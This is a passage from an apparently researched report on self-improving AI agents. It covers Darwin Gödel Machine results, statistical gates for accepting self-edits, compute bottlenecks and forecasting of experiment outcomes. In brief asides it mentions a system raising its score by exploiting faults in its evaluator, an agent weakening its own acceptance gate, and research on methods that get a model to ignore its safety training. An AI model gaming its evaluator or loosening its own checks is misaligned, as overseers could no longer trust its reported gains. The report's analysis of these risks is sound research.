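Suppose the parent agent failed 40 tasks and the new agent solves 4 of them. If the failure shown made no difference to which tasks were solved, there would be a 10 per cent chance that it was among those 4. Calculating this chance for each of the 145 suitable edits and adding up the results gives 16.4 expected repairs of the task shown. The actual number was 12.

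The new agents solved 8.3 per cent of the failed tasks that were shown and 11.6 per cent of the other failures. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it is the opposite of what would be expected if the feedback helped. A modest benefit is still possible, but if seeing a failure had made its repair 8 percentage points more likely, the study would have had about an 89 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

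The way the system passes on feedback may explain part of this result. It prompts o1 to suggest a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code is never shown the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same suggestion, a tool for editing a range of lines. A change like that could help across tasks without especially helping with the one that led to it, in which case it would count as no benefit by this measure.

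But the average edit helped little anywhere. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Goals written by people, such as reducing the number of attempts that change no code, led to no larger gains on average than the goals o1 suggested.

Rong He then simulated the runs, assuming that the average effect of an edit was zero. The simulated archives reached a median best score of 51 per cent, against 50 per cent in the real run. The simulation took the spread of edit effects, the share of working agents and the measurement noise from the real runs, so the close match is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. The simulation shows that selection among edits with no average benefit would be enough to explain the rise, though other explanations remain possible.

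Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with better coding scores would be better at improving itself, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would speed up its own improvement. Rong He found no sign that higher-scoring parents produced more helpful edits, which weakens that idea. Self-editing did give the system more working agents to select from. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made every edit. The success rate rose during the run with self-editing and fell without it, perhaps because the later code was harder for the starting agent to edit.

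Other experiments in the study showed the failure to the model making the edit. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. It then saw one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The rewrites fixed the question shown in 14 of 27 cases, nearly twice the 7.6 expected by chance. But they lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 of the 27 raised it. Many changed a line about the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space before answering or gave its answer in a form the marking program couldn't read.

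Feedback worked better when many failures had the same cause. In one version, the instructions contained planted mistakes, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Rewrites made after seeing a failure raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Even then, the model often misunderstood what had gone wrong. Another planted rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking program required "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the model decided it had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem.

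A second set of experiments scored the edits on questions that the editing model had never seen. For Qwen3-4B, an edit was 20 percentage points more likely to fix a failed question if the editing model had seen that question than if it had seen another failure of the same type. The increase for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was about 7 points, which could have been due to chance. Eight rounds of editing raised Qwen3-4B's score by 13 to 15 points when there was a planted rule to remove, and by less than one point when there wasn't.

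Both models are much smaller than the ones developers use for serious coding work, so a stronger model might diagnose its failures better. But better diagnosis can't help much if the agent can't edit what caused the failure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only about 17 per cent of failures had one of the two signs of a software problem that the study could measure, such as an attempt that changed no code. Some of the others may have come from the limits of the language model, which the agent couldn't retrain.

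Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that more detailed records make failures easier to diagnose. Recuris identified the part of memory responsible for a failure 64.8 per cent of the time when it had a structured record of what the agent knew, did and observed at each step, but only 13 per cent of the time when it had just the final result. Finding the responsible part reduces the number of edits worth trying, though it doesn't guarantee a good repair.

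### Is testing necessary or only convenient?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers replaced proof with testing because they could run tests but couldn't write the proofs. Testing was the better method available to them in 2025 for an agent whose tasks a program could score, but this doesn't establish that testing is necessary.

Some evidence supports the claim that these agents need to test their changes. The version that always edited the newest working agent had o1's suggestions and the same failure logs, but it kept edits regardless of their score. It gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. If o1's suggestions had been reliably good, accepting them on trust should have produced steady progress.

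But none of the restricted versions had a strong model read each proposed edit, predict its effect and reject the bad ones before anyone ran them. A model that could often tell which edits would break more tasks than they repaired could make most tests of those edits unnecessary. The models that made and suggested these edits date from 2024, and researchers could repeat the experiment with much better ones. The edits had little benefit on average, which leaves a lot of room for better reasoning to improve the results.

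A developer could learn most of what they need to know about one of the successful edits by reasoning alone. The starting agent sometimes submitted no code changes, and the edit makes it try again when that happens. An empty submission can't solve a task that requires changing the code, so trying again can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the edit can't lower the score as long as the extra attempts don't exceed a time limit. Running the benchmark is still the practical way to find out how many more tasks the agent solves with the edit.

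All of these tests were also computational experiments. The software problems in SWE-bench come from outside the system, but people had collected them before the run started. The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* can bring in training data from the internet, but they also judge it by running benchmarks on their own computers. None of these systems has to wait for a customer to use a new version or for a laboratory result, so their success is little evidence for or against the information claim.

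The loop depends on people choosing suitable tests. While o1 was diagnosing failures, it could see SWE-bench's hidden tests, and a better model might have noticed that some of them rejected correct solutions. But the agent could not have corrected those tests, because it wasn't allowed to change them.

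## How much testing shows that a change helped?

If a coding agent solves 12 of 60 tasks, then 15 of 60 after gaining a new editing tool, it may have improved or it may have been lucky. If the two versions were equally good and each faced its own 60 tasks, the new one would still finish at least three ahead nearly 30 per cent of the time. Deciding whether to keep a change based on its score is therefore a statistical decision. The number of tasks needed depends on how large the gain is, how many candidate changes the system has tried and how often it has used the same tasks before.

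### False acceptances and missed improvements

An acceptance test can pass a change that doesn't help or reject one that does. Requiring the changed system to outscore the old one by a larger margin makes the first error rarer but the second more common. Reducing both errors at once takes more evidence.

The chance that an accepted change helps also depends on how many of the candidates are helpful. Suppose a test accepts 80 per cent of helpful changes and 5 per cent of useless ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are helpful, it accepts 80 helpful changes and 45 useless ones, so 36 per cent of the accepted changes are useless. If better reasoning raises the number of helpful candidates to 500, the same test accepts 400 helpful changes and 25 useless ones, and the useless share falls to 6 per cent. Internal reasoning can therefore make accepted changes much more reliable for the same amount of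 testing, even if it never replaces a test.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

Suppose the old version of an agent solves 50 per cent of tasks and the new one solves 52 per cent. The developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent tasks for each version is about:

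$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. This test checks for a difference in either direction. A gate that checks only for improvements needs about 7,700 tasks.

The formula divides by the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 39,000 tasks per version, while a ten-point gain takes fewer than 400. If a system makes its large improvements first, each later one will be harder to confirm.

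Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because only the tasks on which they disagree help show which is better. If the new version solves 6 per cent of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4 per cent that the old one solves, about 1,950 tasks are enough to detect the two-point gain. The reduction is smaller when a change affects many results. A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run changed the outcome of 13 out of 58 tasks. At that rate, detecting a two-point gain takes about 4,400 tasks, far more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

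Testing on more tasks doesn't help if the change being tested is to the training procedure. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes showing that one trained model is better from showing that the procedure that produced it is better. Two runs of the same procedure give different models because their random starting values differ. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, a developer needs about 16 runs each of the old and new procedures to detect a one-point gain reliably. For a large model, those runs would cost far more than the tests.

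### Picking the luckiest candidate

Now suppose a system tries 100 candidates that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and scores each on 200 tasks. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 100 candidates each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on any task, and each is tested on 200 tasks, the highest of 100 independent scores will be about 59 per cent, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. On 200 fresh tasks, the winner would average 50 per cent. Its lead is smaller if the candidates mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises all their scores equally.

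A developer can avoid this error by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and confirming it on another. But a test that accepts 5 per cent of useless changes still has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one useless change out of 20, even if each is tested on fresh tasks.

### Reusing the same tasks

Reusing one set of tasks can also make changes look more helpful than they are. Suppose 3 per cent of the evaluation tasks happen to involve leap years, compared with 0.3 per cent of the tasks that users bring. An agent that sees its failures adds a rule for leap years and gains almost three percentage points on the evaluation, but less than a third of a point in use. Its next edit addresses another peculiarity of the same set. After 50 rounds, the agent may have adapted to those tasks in dozens of small ways without trying to deceive anyone.

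The ordinary calculations fail here because they assume that nobody used the test tasks to design the candidate. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, restore that assumption by limiting what the system learns from each test. Their gate, REUSE, tells it only which candidate the gate accepted, if any. The evaluation set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions, and those sequences can be counted. With $K$ candidates per round, the number of possible histories before round $t$ that contain $p$ acceptances is:

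$$\binom{t-1}{p} K^p$$

REUSE divides its allowance for error among all the comparisons possible under any of these histories. With eight candidates per round and a total allowance of 5 per cent, each comparison in the first round gets about 0.16 per cent. By round ten, after two acceptances, each gets about two billionths. The evidence required grows only logarithmically as this share shrinks. If the two versions disagree on a tenth of the set's 2,000 tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points in the first round to about 4.5 in the tenth.

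Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that learns to classify forest cover. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and the researchers judged the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that no gate had used. With 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE made no false acceptances in 30 runs, while a gate that always took the highest-scoring candidate made 75, nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted.

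Yet the two gates had almost the same true gain, 7.04 points for the simple gate and 7.02 for REUSE. Most of the simple gate's mistakes can't have done much lasting harm, and its final gain on the evaluation set was only 0.43 points higher than its true gain. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that reused benchmarks often mislead less than worst-case theory predicts. A gate can also be too strict, as with one that divided its allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons and made no false acceptances but gained only 2.35 points.

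Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, limit what the system can become instead of what it learns from each test. They describe a "utility-learning tension", in which a change improves the system's score on the evidence it has but makes it flexible enough to fit almost any evidence. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can match any pattern of yes and no answers at ten points on a line, so a perfect match there is no evidence that it will be right at an eleventh. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Learning can be guaranteed for every possible source of data only if the VC dimension of everything the system could become stays below some fixed limit.

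Their gate therefore requires the new version to beat the old one by a margin on validation data and to belong to a family of limited VC dimension chosen before anyone looks at those data. The margin allows for the predictor in that family whose score is most inflated by luck, so the system can reuse the data any number of times. But the margin grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of VC dimension to the number of examples, so a large neural network might need billions of validation examples to pass. Wang and colleagues accept that modern networks often learn much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about unlimited flexibility than as a practical gate for a language model.

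They also point out that the guarantee fails if the system can weaken its own gate. A second gate protecting the first would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. Wu and colleagues put their evaluator and its records outside the part of the system that can change.

### One error budget for a whole run

A Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. It limits the chance of accepting any change that doesn't help, over the whole run, to a chosen budget such as 5 per cent. One way to divide a budget $\delta$ is to give attempt $k$ the share $\delta/[k(k+1)]$. The first three attempts then get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of the budget, and the total never exceeds $\delta$ however long the run lasts.

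Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a program that sorts images into 100 categories. It trained three candidates with different learning rates, picked the best on one set of images and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from another set. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the gate refused it. Each test took about half a minute of computing, while training each set of three candidates took about 70 minutes.

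Such caution is only sometimes worth the extra evaluations. In 2,000 simulated runs on a numerical problem, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none, and its average final success rate was 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the quick check, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, applied separately to each candidate, also accepted no useless or harmful changes and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. When the problem demanded more precise answers, the quick check did as well as both other methods.

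A shrinking budget also makes small improvements hard to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated that one modest gain would pass their test 29 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, but less than 5 per cent of the time at the level left for a tenth attempt. At that stricter level, even the best possible test on the same 512 observations would accept it at most 15 per cent of the time. They also proved that a system with this kind of budget will accept only a finite number of changes if there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence from each test. To keep improving, it needs larger tests or another way to justify its decisions.

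### The greedy gate and a more tolerant one

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, look for a compromise between strict gates and what they call the greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. In one run, a proposed edit told an agent solving programming problems to check its program against the first example in the problem before stopping. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and the average rose from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent, so the greedy gate accepted the edit. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1 to 67 per cent.

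The validation result was weak evidence. If two equally good versions get different results on six problems, the new one wins at least four of them 34 per cent of the time. One of the later failures suggests how the edit did damage. The task was to count the days off in a year of any length, and the first example contained only whole weeks. The edited agent wrote a program that handled whole weeks correctly but miscounted the days left over.

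Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, asks an easier question than whether a candidate is better. It looks for evidence that the candidate is less than 10 points worse, an approach that medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. TRUST treats the evidence as money in a series of bets. It starts with one unit and updates its capital $M$ after each task:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}}\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{Y - u}{u}\right)$$

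For tasks with a simple pass or fail, $Y$ is 1 for a win (only the candidate succeeds), 0 for a loss (only the current version succeeds) and 0.5 for a tie. With a tolerance of 10 points, $u$ is 0.45. If the share of capital at stake, $\eta$, is 0.5, a win multiplies the capital by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is 10 or more points worse, the capital doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units. TRUST can stop testing and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches the required amount.

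The amount of testing needed varies. TRUST spreads a total budget over the rounds and relaxes its standard as it accepts more changes, because it limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, not the chance of accepting even one. A language model also reads each proposal and directs more of the budget to promising ones. $u$ rises slightly for tasks that the system may have used before.

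The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of accepted changes make the agent worse by 10 points or more. It holds even if the language model judges the proposals badly. But it assumes that reusing tasks makes bad changes look only slightly better than they are. In the main experiments, a change that is really 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues offer no way to find the right allowance for this effect from data. The guarantee also permits a long series of nine-point losses. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction models, where it is called "bio-creep".

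The experiments covered two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two language models. Each gate ran for 30 rounds, five times per combination, with at most 40 validation tasks per round. These are the averages across all six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that didn't help (%) | Helpful changes accepted (%) | Largest drop during a run (points) |
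|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 22.4 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, less strict version | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the greedy gate and avoided its large drops, but it finished only 1.2 points ahead and did worse in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted half of the helpful changes, and these made up for many bad ones it also accepted. The figures for changes that didn't help are uncertain, because the researchers judged every change on 300 test tasks, too few to tell a small gain from a small loss.

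TRUST seems to work with so few tasks because of its tolerance. On one benchmark, it accepted no changes when Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. At 15 points, more than half of the changes it accepted didn't help. The starting agent also had deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page. Repairing a fault like that produces a gain large enough to show up in 40 tasks, but changes to an agent without such faults would probably rarely help that much.

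TRUST's final score on that benchmark was 44.9 per cent with the language model's advice and 43.8 per cent without it. This comparison is directly relevant to whether reasoning can replace testing, but the standard errors were above one point, so the advice may have made no difference.

### Does the test measure what matters?

All these guarantees apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang and colleagues report that when Codex chose data for one of the Qwen models, gains on the questions the agents could see carried over to the hidden ones, although the hidden gains averaged only about 0.3 points. In four of the five subjects, all but coding, the hidden questions came from the same benchmark as the visible ones, so the results are better evidence about new questions than about new kinds of work.

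A score can also rise without much change in ability. The largest relative gain in those experiments was in medicine, but before training, the small model that achieved it had often failed to end its answers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish its answers so that the marking program could read them, which is useful but isn't medical knowledge. A developer could separate the two effects by marking the content of the old model's unfinished answers, or by testing both versions in a different format. A system may also raise its score by exploiting faults in its evaluator, and adding more tasks marked by the same evaluator may never reveal this.

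Averages also hide rare failures. A change might raise the overall success rate by two points while ruining the agent's work on a kind of task that makes up one request in 10,000. A test with 9,800 random tasks is large enough to detect the two-point gain, but it has about a 38 per cent chance of containing no task of that kind. To catch such a failure reliably, the developer would have to anticipate it and write tests for it.

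## Does the cost of experiments limit automated AI research?

The cost of experiments limits AI research whenever researchers have more good ideas than they can afford to test. Automation could make this much more common, because AI might supply ideas faster without making chips cheaper. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. The main attempt to measure this produced two opposite answers.

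### Why small experiments can mislead

AI researchers usually have to test a change to training by experiment, as they do with the training mix. A full-size run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so they try most ideas on small models.

Results from small models sometimes hold for large models too. METR gives the example of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Its inventors developed it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and other developers have since adopted it widely. But METR warns that for some changes to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute to measure the effect on a leading model accurately.

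Small experiments mislead when the benefit of a change depends on the size of the model. Suppose a small test uses one unit of compute and the full-size run will use 10,000. With $n$ units of compute, the current method has an error of $100 \times n^{-0.05}$ and a proposed method has an error of $95 \times n^{-0.04}$:

| Compute (units) | Error, current method | Error, proposed method |
|---|---|---|
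| 1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 65.7 |

A researcher who ran only the smallest test would adopt the new method and make the final model worse. If they instead tested both methods at 1, 10 and 100 units, they would see the lead shrink from 5.0 to 2.5 to 0.4, and could work out that it would soon disappear. Those six runs use 222 units, about 2 per cent of one full-size run. Real results are noisier, though, and a trend can change beyond the largest size tested.

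Even small experiments can use up most of a research budget. A training run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, but when METR had AI agents work on it, experiments made up around 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks a better set-up would cost much less. Its agents always had four servers of Nvidia H100 chips available, and they probably ran more experiments than they needed.

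### What extra researchers can do without extra compute

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, with equal weight on each input, it is:

$$Y = \left[\frac{1}{2}\, C^{\rho} + \frac{1}{2}\, L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of research progress, $C$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour by people or AI. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If $\sigma$ is below one, a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of progress, however much labour there is.

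Let $C$ and $L$ both equal 1 today, so that $Y$ is also 1. Now keep compute fixed and add labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula simplifies to:

$$Y = \frac{2L}{1 + L}$$

Ten times as much labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 1.98 times as fast, and unlimited labour only doubles its speed.

At an elasticity of 0.9, $\rho$ is −1/9. As $L$ grows, $L^{-1/9}$ shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains:

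$$Y \to \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{-9} = 2^9 = 512$$

Unlimited labour now makes research 512 times as fast. The table gives the speed of research for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed:

| Labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
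| 1 million times | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 512 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With a hundred times as much labour, elasticities of 0.9 and 1 give fairly similar results, even though 0.9 implies a ceiling and 1 doesn't. The difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters much more at that point. With an elasticity of 0.9, even a million times as much labour gets less than a fifth of the way to the ceiling of 512.

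Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this formula to argue that the need for experiments would stop a rapid takeoff. Epoch had no good estimate for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, that limits research to five or six times its present speed. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit research to between about 2 and 100 times its present speed. But manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, because AI researchers routinely learn about large models by building much smaller ones, and a factory can't learn how a washing machine will turn out that way.

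### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. If a company chooses the cheapest combination of compute and labour for its research, the formula implies that:

$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company will use four times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because researchers and compute are harder to substitute for each other.

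Whitfill and Wu's data have 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, compute prices from chip rental prices, and training compute from Epoch. They had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

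The first version of the calculation uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. At that value, the two are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

The second version counts experiments instead of compute. As leading models grow, a test at or near full size needs more compute, so the same number of chips pays for fewer tests. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the largest models, as:

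$$E = x \cdot \frac{C}{T}$$

$T$ is the compute a company spends on training its models, and $x$ measures how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth of full size are accurate enough, $x$ is 1,000. With $E$ in place of $C$, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

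The same data can give such different answers because compute became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls by 90%, but a leading model takes a hundred times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before. If a company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute, it is buying much more compute as the price falls, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But it is also spending more on experiments even though each one has become more expensive, which suggests that labour can't replace them.

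The data don't show which version is right. Adding training compute to the calculation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if total compute were the right measure. That counts against the first version. But the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second version more than the first. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through $x$, so the calculation treats one of its two inputs as constant. Whitfill and Wu say this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit they report for the second version isn't strong evidence for it.

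They repeated the calculation in several ways and describe the results as similar. With only DeepMind's data, which include the best wage figures, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line at one. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of about 300. The data also cover only four companies, all growing quickly, in years when AI did little of the research.

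Whitfill and Wu also work out when an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed amount of compute. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible provided that new ideas don't become hard to find too quickly. If it is below one, an explosion needs each improvement to make further proportional improvements easier to find. If improvements did become easier to find in this way, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

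Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and leave labour out of their main model. In this model, experiment compute is the only input to research on algorithms, so if compute grows half as fast, progress is also half as fast in the long run. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Using OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, they estimate that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues. The estimate is useful if compute is the bottleneck, but the model assumes this rather than showing it. The derivation also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, whereas METR reported in January 2026 that growth had been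 faster since 2024.

### Getting more from the same compute

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought, a research organisation, says it thinks compute will limit research much less than manufacturing estimates suggest. Its main argument is that researchers need experiments and can learn to run more of them on the same chips.

The largest savings may come from running smaller experiments, which raises $x$ in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If researchers learn to extrapolate from tests a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth, they can run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that $x$ makes no difference to their conclusions if it stays fixed, for example if AI is no better than people at extrapolating. But extrapolation depends partly on reasoning, so a more intelligent AI could plausibly keep improving at it. Someone would still have to run a few large experiments to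 check the extrapolations.

A sceptic might answer that some results appear only in near-frontier experiments, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of these. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company gets twice as much out of its research compute, but its next full-size model also gets twice as much out of the training compute, so the ratio between the two is unchanged. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Progress should have slowed down if it depended on that number.

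This is good evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. It doesn't show that compute was unimportant, because total research compute also grew enormously over those years, and progress might have been faster with more full-size tests. Forethought's history also fits poorly with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that each company's ratio of research to training compute stayed the same.

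Researchers can also choose their experiments better and stop bad ones early. Suppose a company has 100 ideas and each full test takes ten days on one server. Testing them all takes 1,000 server-days. If the company runs every test for one day, drops the 80 that look worst and finishes the other 20, it needs only 280. But the 80 may include an idea that starts slowly and would have done best in the end. A researcher who understands why some methods start slowly can reduce that risk by reasoning about which tests to continue.

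More efficient code is easier to check. If a rewrite halves the time a training run takes without changing the result, the company can run twice as many experiments. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* makes a broader version of this point. The production function describes how much research a given amount of labour and compute produces at one time, but not how earlier discoveries make the same chips more productive later. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double the speed of research, but if better algorithms double what each chip can do, the maximum speed doubles too. A complete model has to include both this feedback and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their model of takeoff.

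Forethought adds that estimates from other industries cover the effect of hiring more workers, not of making them smarter or faster. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. The median answer was six times faster. These are only a few people's guesses, but they suggest that better researchers could speed up progress a lot even if compute stays fixed.

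Forethought concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which implies an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1 and a ceiling of at least 32. This estimate is based on conversations with AI researchers and a judgement that lower ceilings are implausible, rather than on measurement. It may well be more accurate than a figure for factories. If so, the cost of experiments would noticeably slow automated research but wouldn't prevent an early acceleration.

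### Can prediction replace running the experiment?

An AI that could predict the result of an experiment accurately enough wouldn't need to run it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested how well language models can do this. The models read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't remember the answer.

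Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. It answered correctly for about 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent even with the same tool, and other leading models did little or no better. Each question was asked twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and two conflicting answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore have scored 25 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that Wen and colleagues use as the score expected from guessing.

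They also compared the system with 25 researchers who worked on language models. On 45 pairs, the majority view of five researchers was right 48.9 per cent of the time and the system was right 64.4 per cent. The difference is only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence for the size of the advantage. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the researchers' accuracy to 60 per cent. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than someone would spend before committing months to a project.

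Training GPT-4.1 on the results of past comparisons raised its score from 51.4 to 77 per cent. Training it instead on its own written reasoning, using only examples that had led to a right answer, left it at 48 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too poor to learn from. The system's skill therefore came from thousands of experiments that other people had already run. It avoids new experiments by learning from these, much as AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures.

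The system was also less accurate when Wen and colleagues tested it on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, some of them generated by AI. It was right 63.6 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but the lower score may be closer to what a company would get, because papers mostly report methods that worked and a company has to choose among many that won't. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with similar training can match or beat leading models at such predictions, but it doesn't include enough experiments to show how much the predictions help someone choose what to work on.

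Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, studied a more practical version of the problem. AI agents had written 895 programs for 26 machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images or predicting a number from a table. Some of these programs take hours to run. Zheng and colleagues asked language models to read two programs for the same task, along with a short report on the data, and predict which would score higher. These are the results for 18,438 pairs:

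| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 61.5 |
| Running both programs on validation data | 72.2 |

The last row shows that running an experiment doesn't always identify the better program either, because a program that scores higher on the validation data sometimes scores lower on the final test. DeepSeek's predictions were 11.5 points better than guessing and experiments were 22.2 points better, so reading the programs took seconds and gave about half the advantage of running them.

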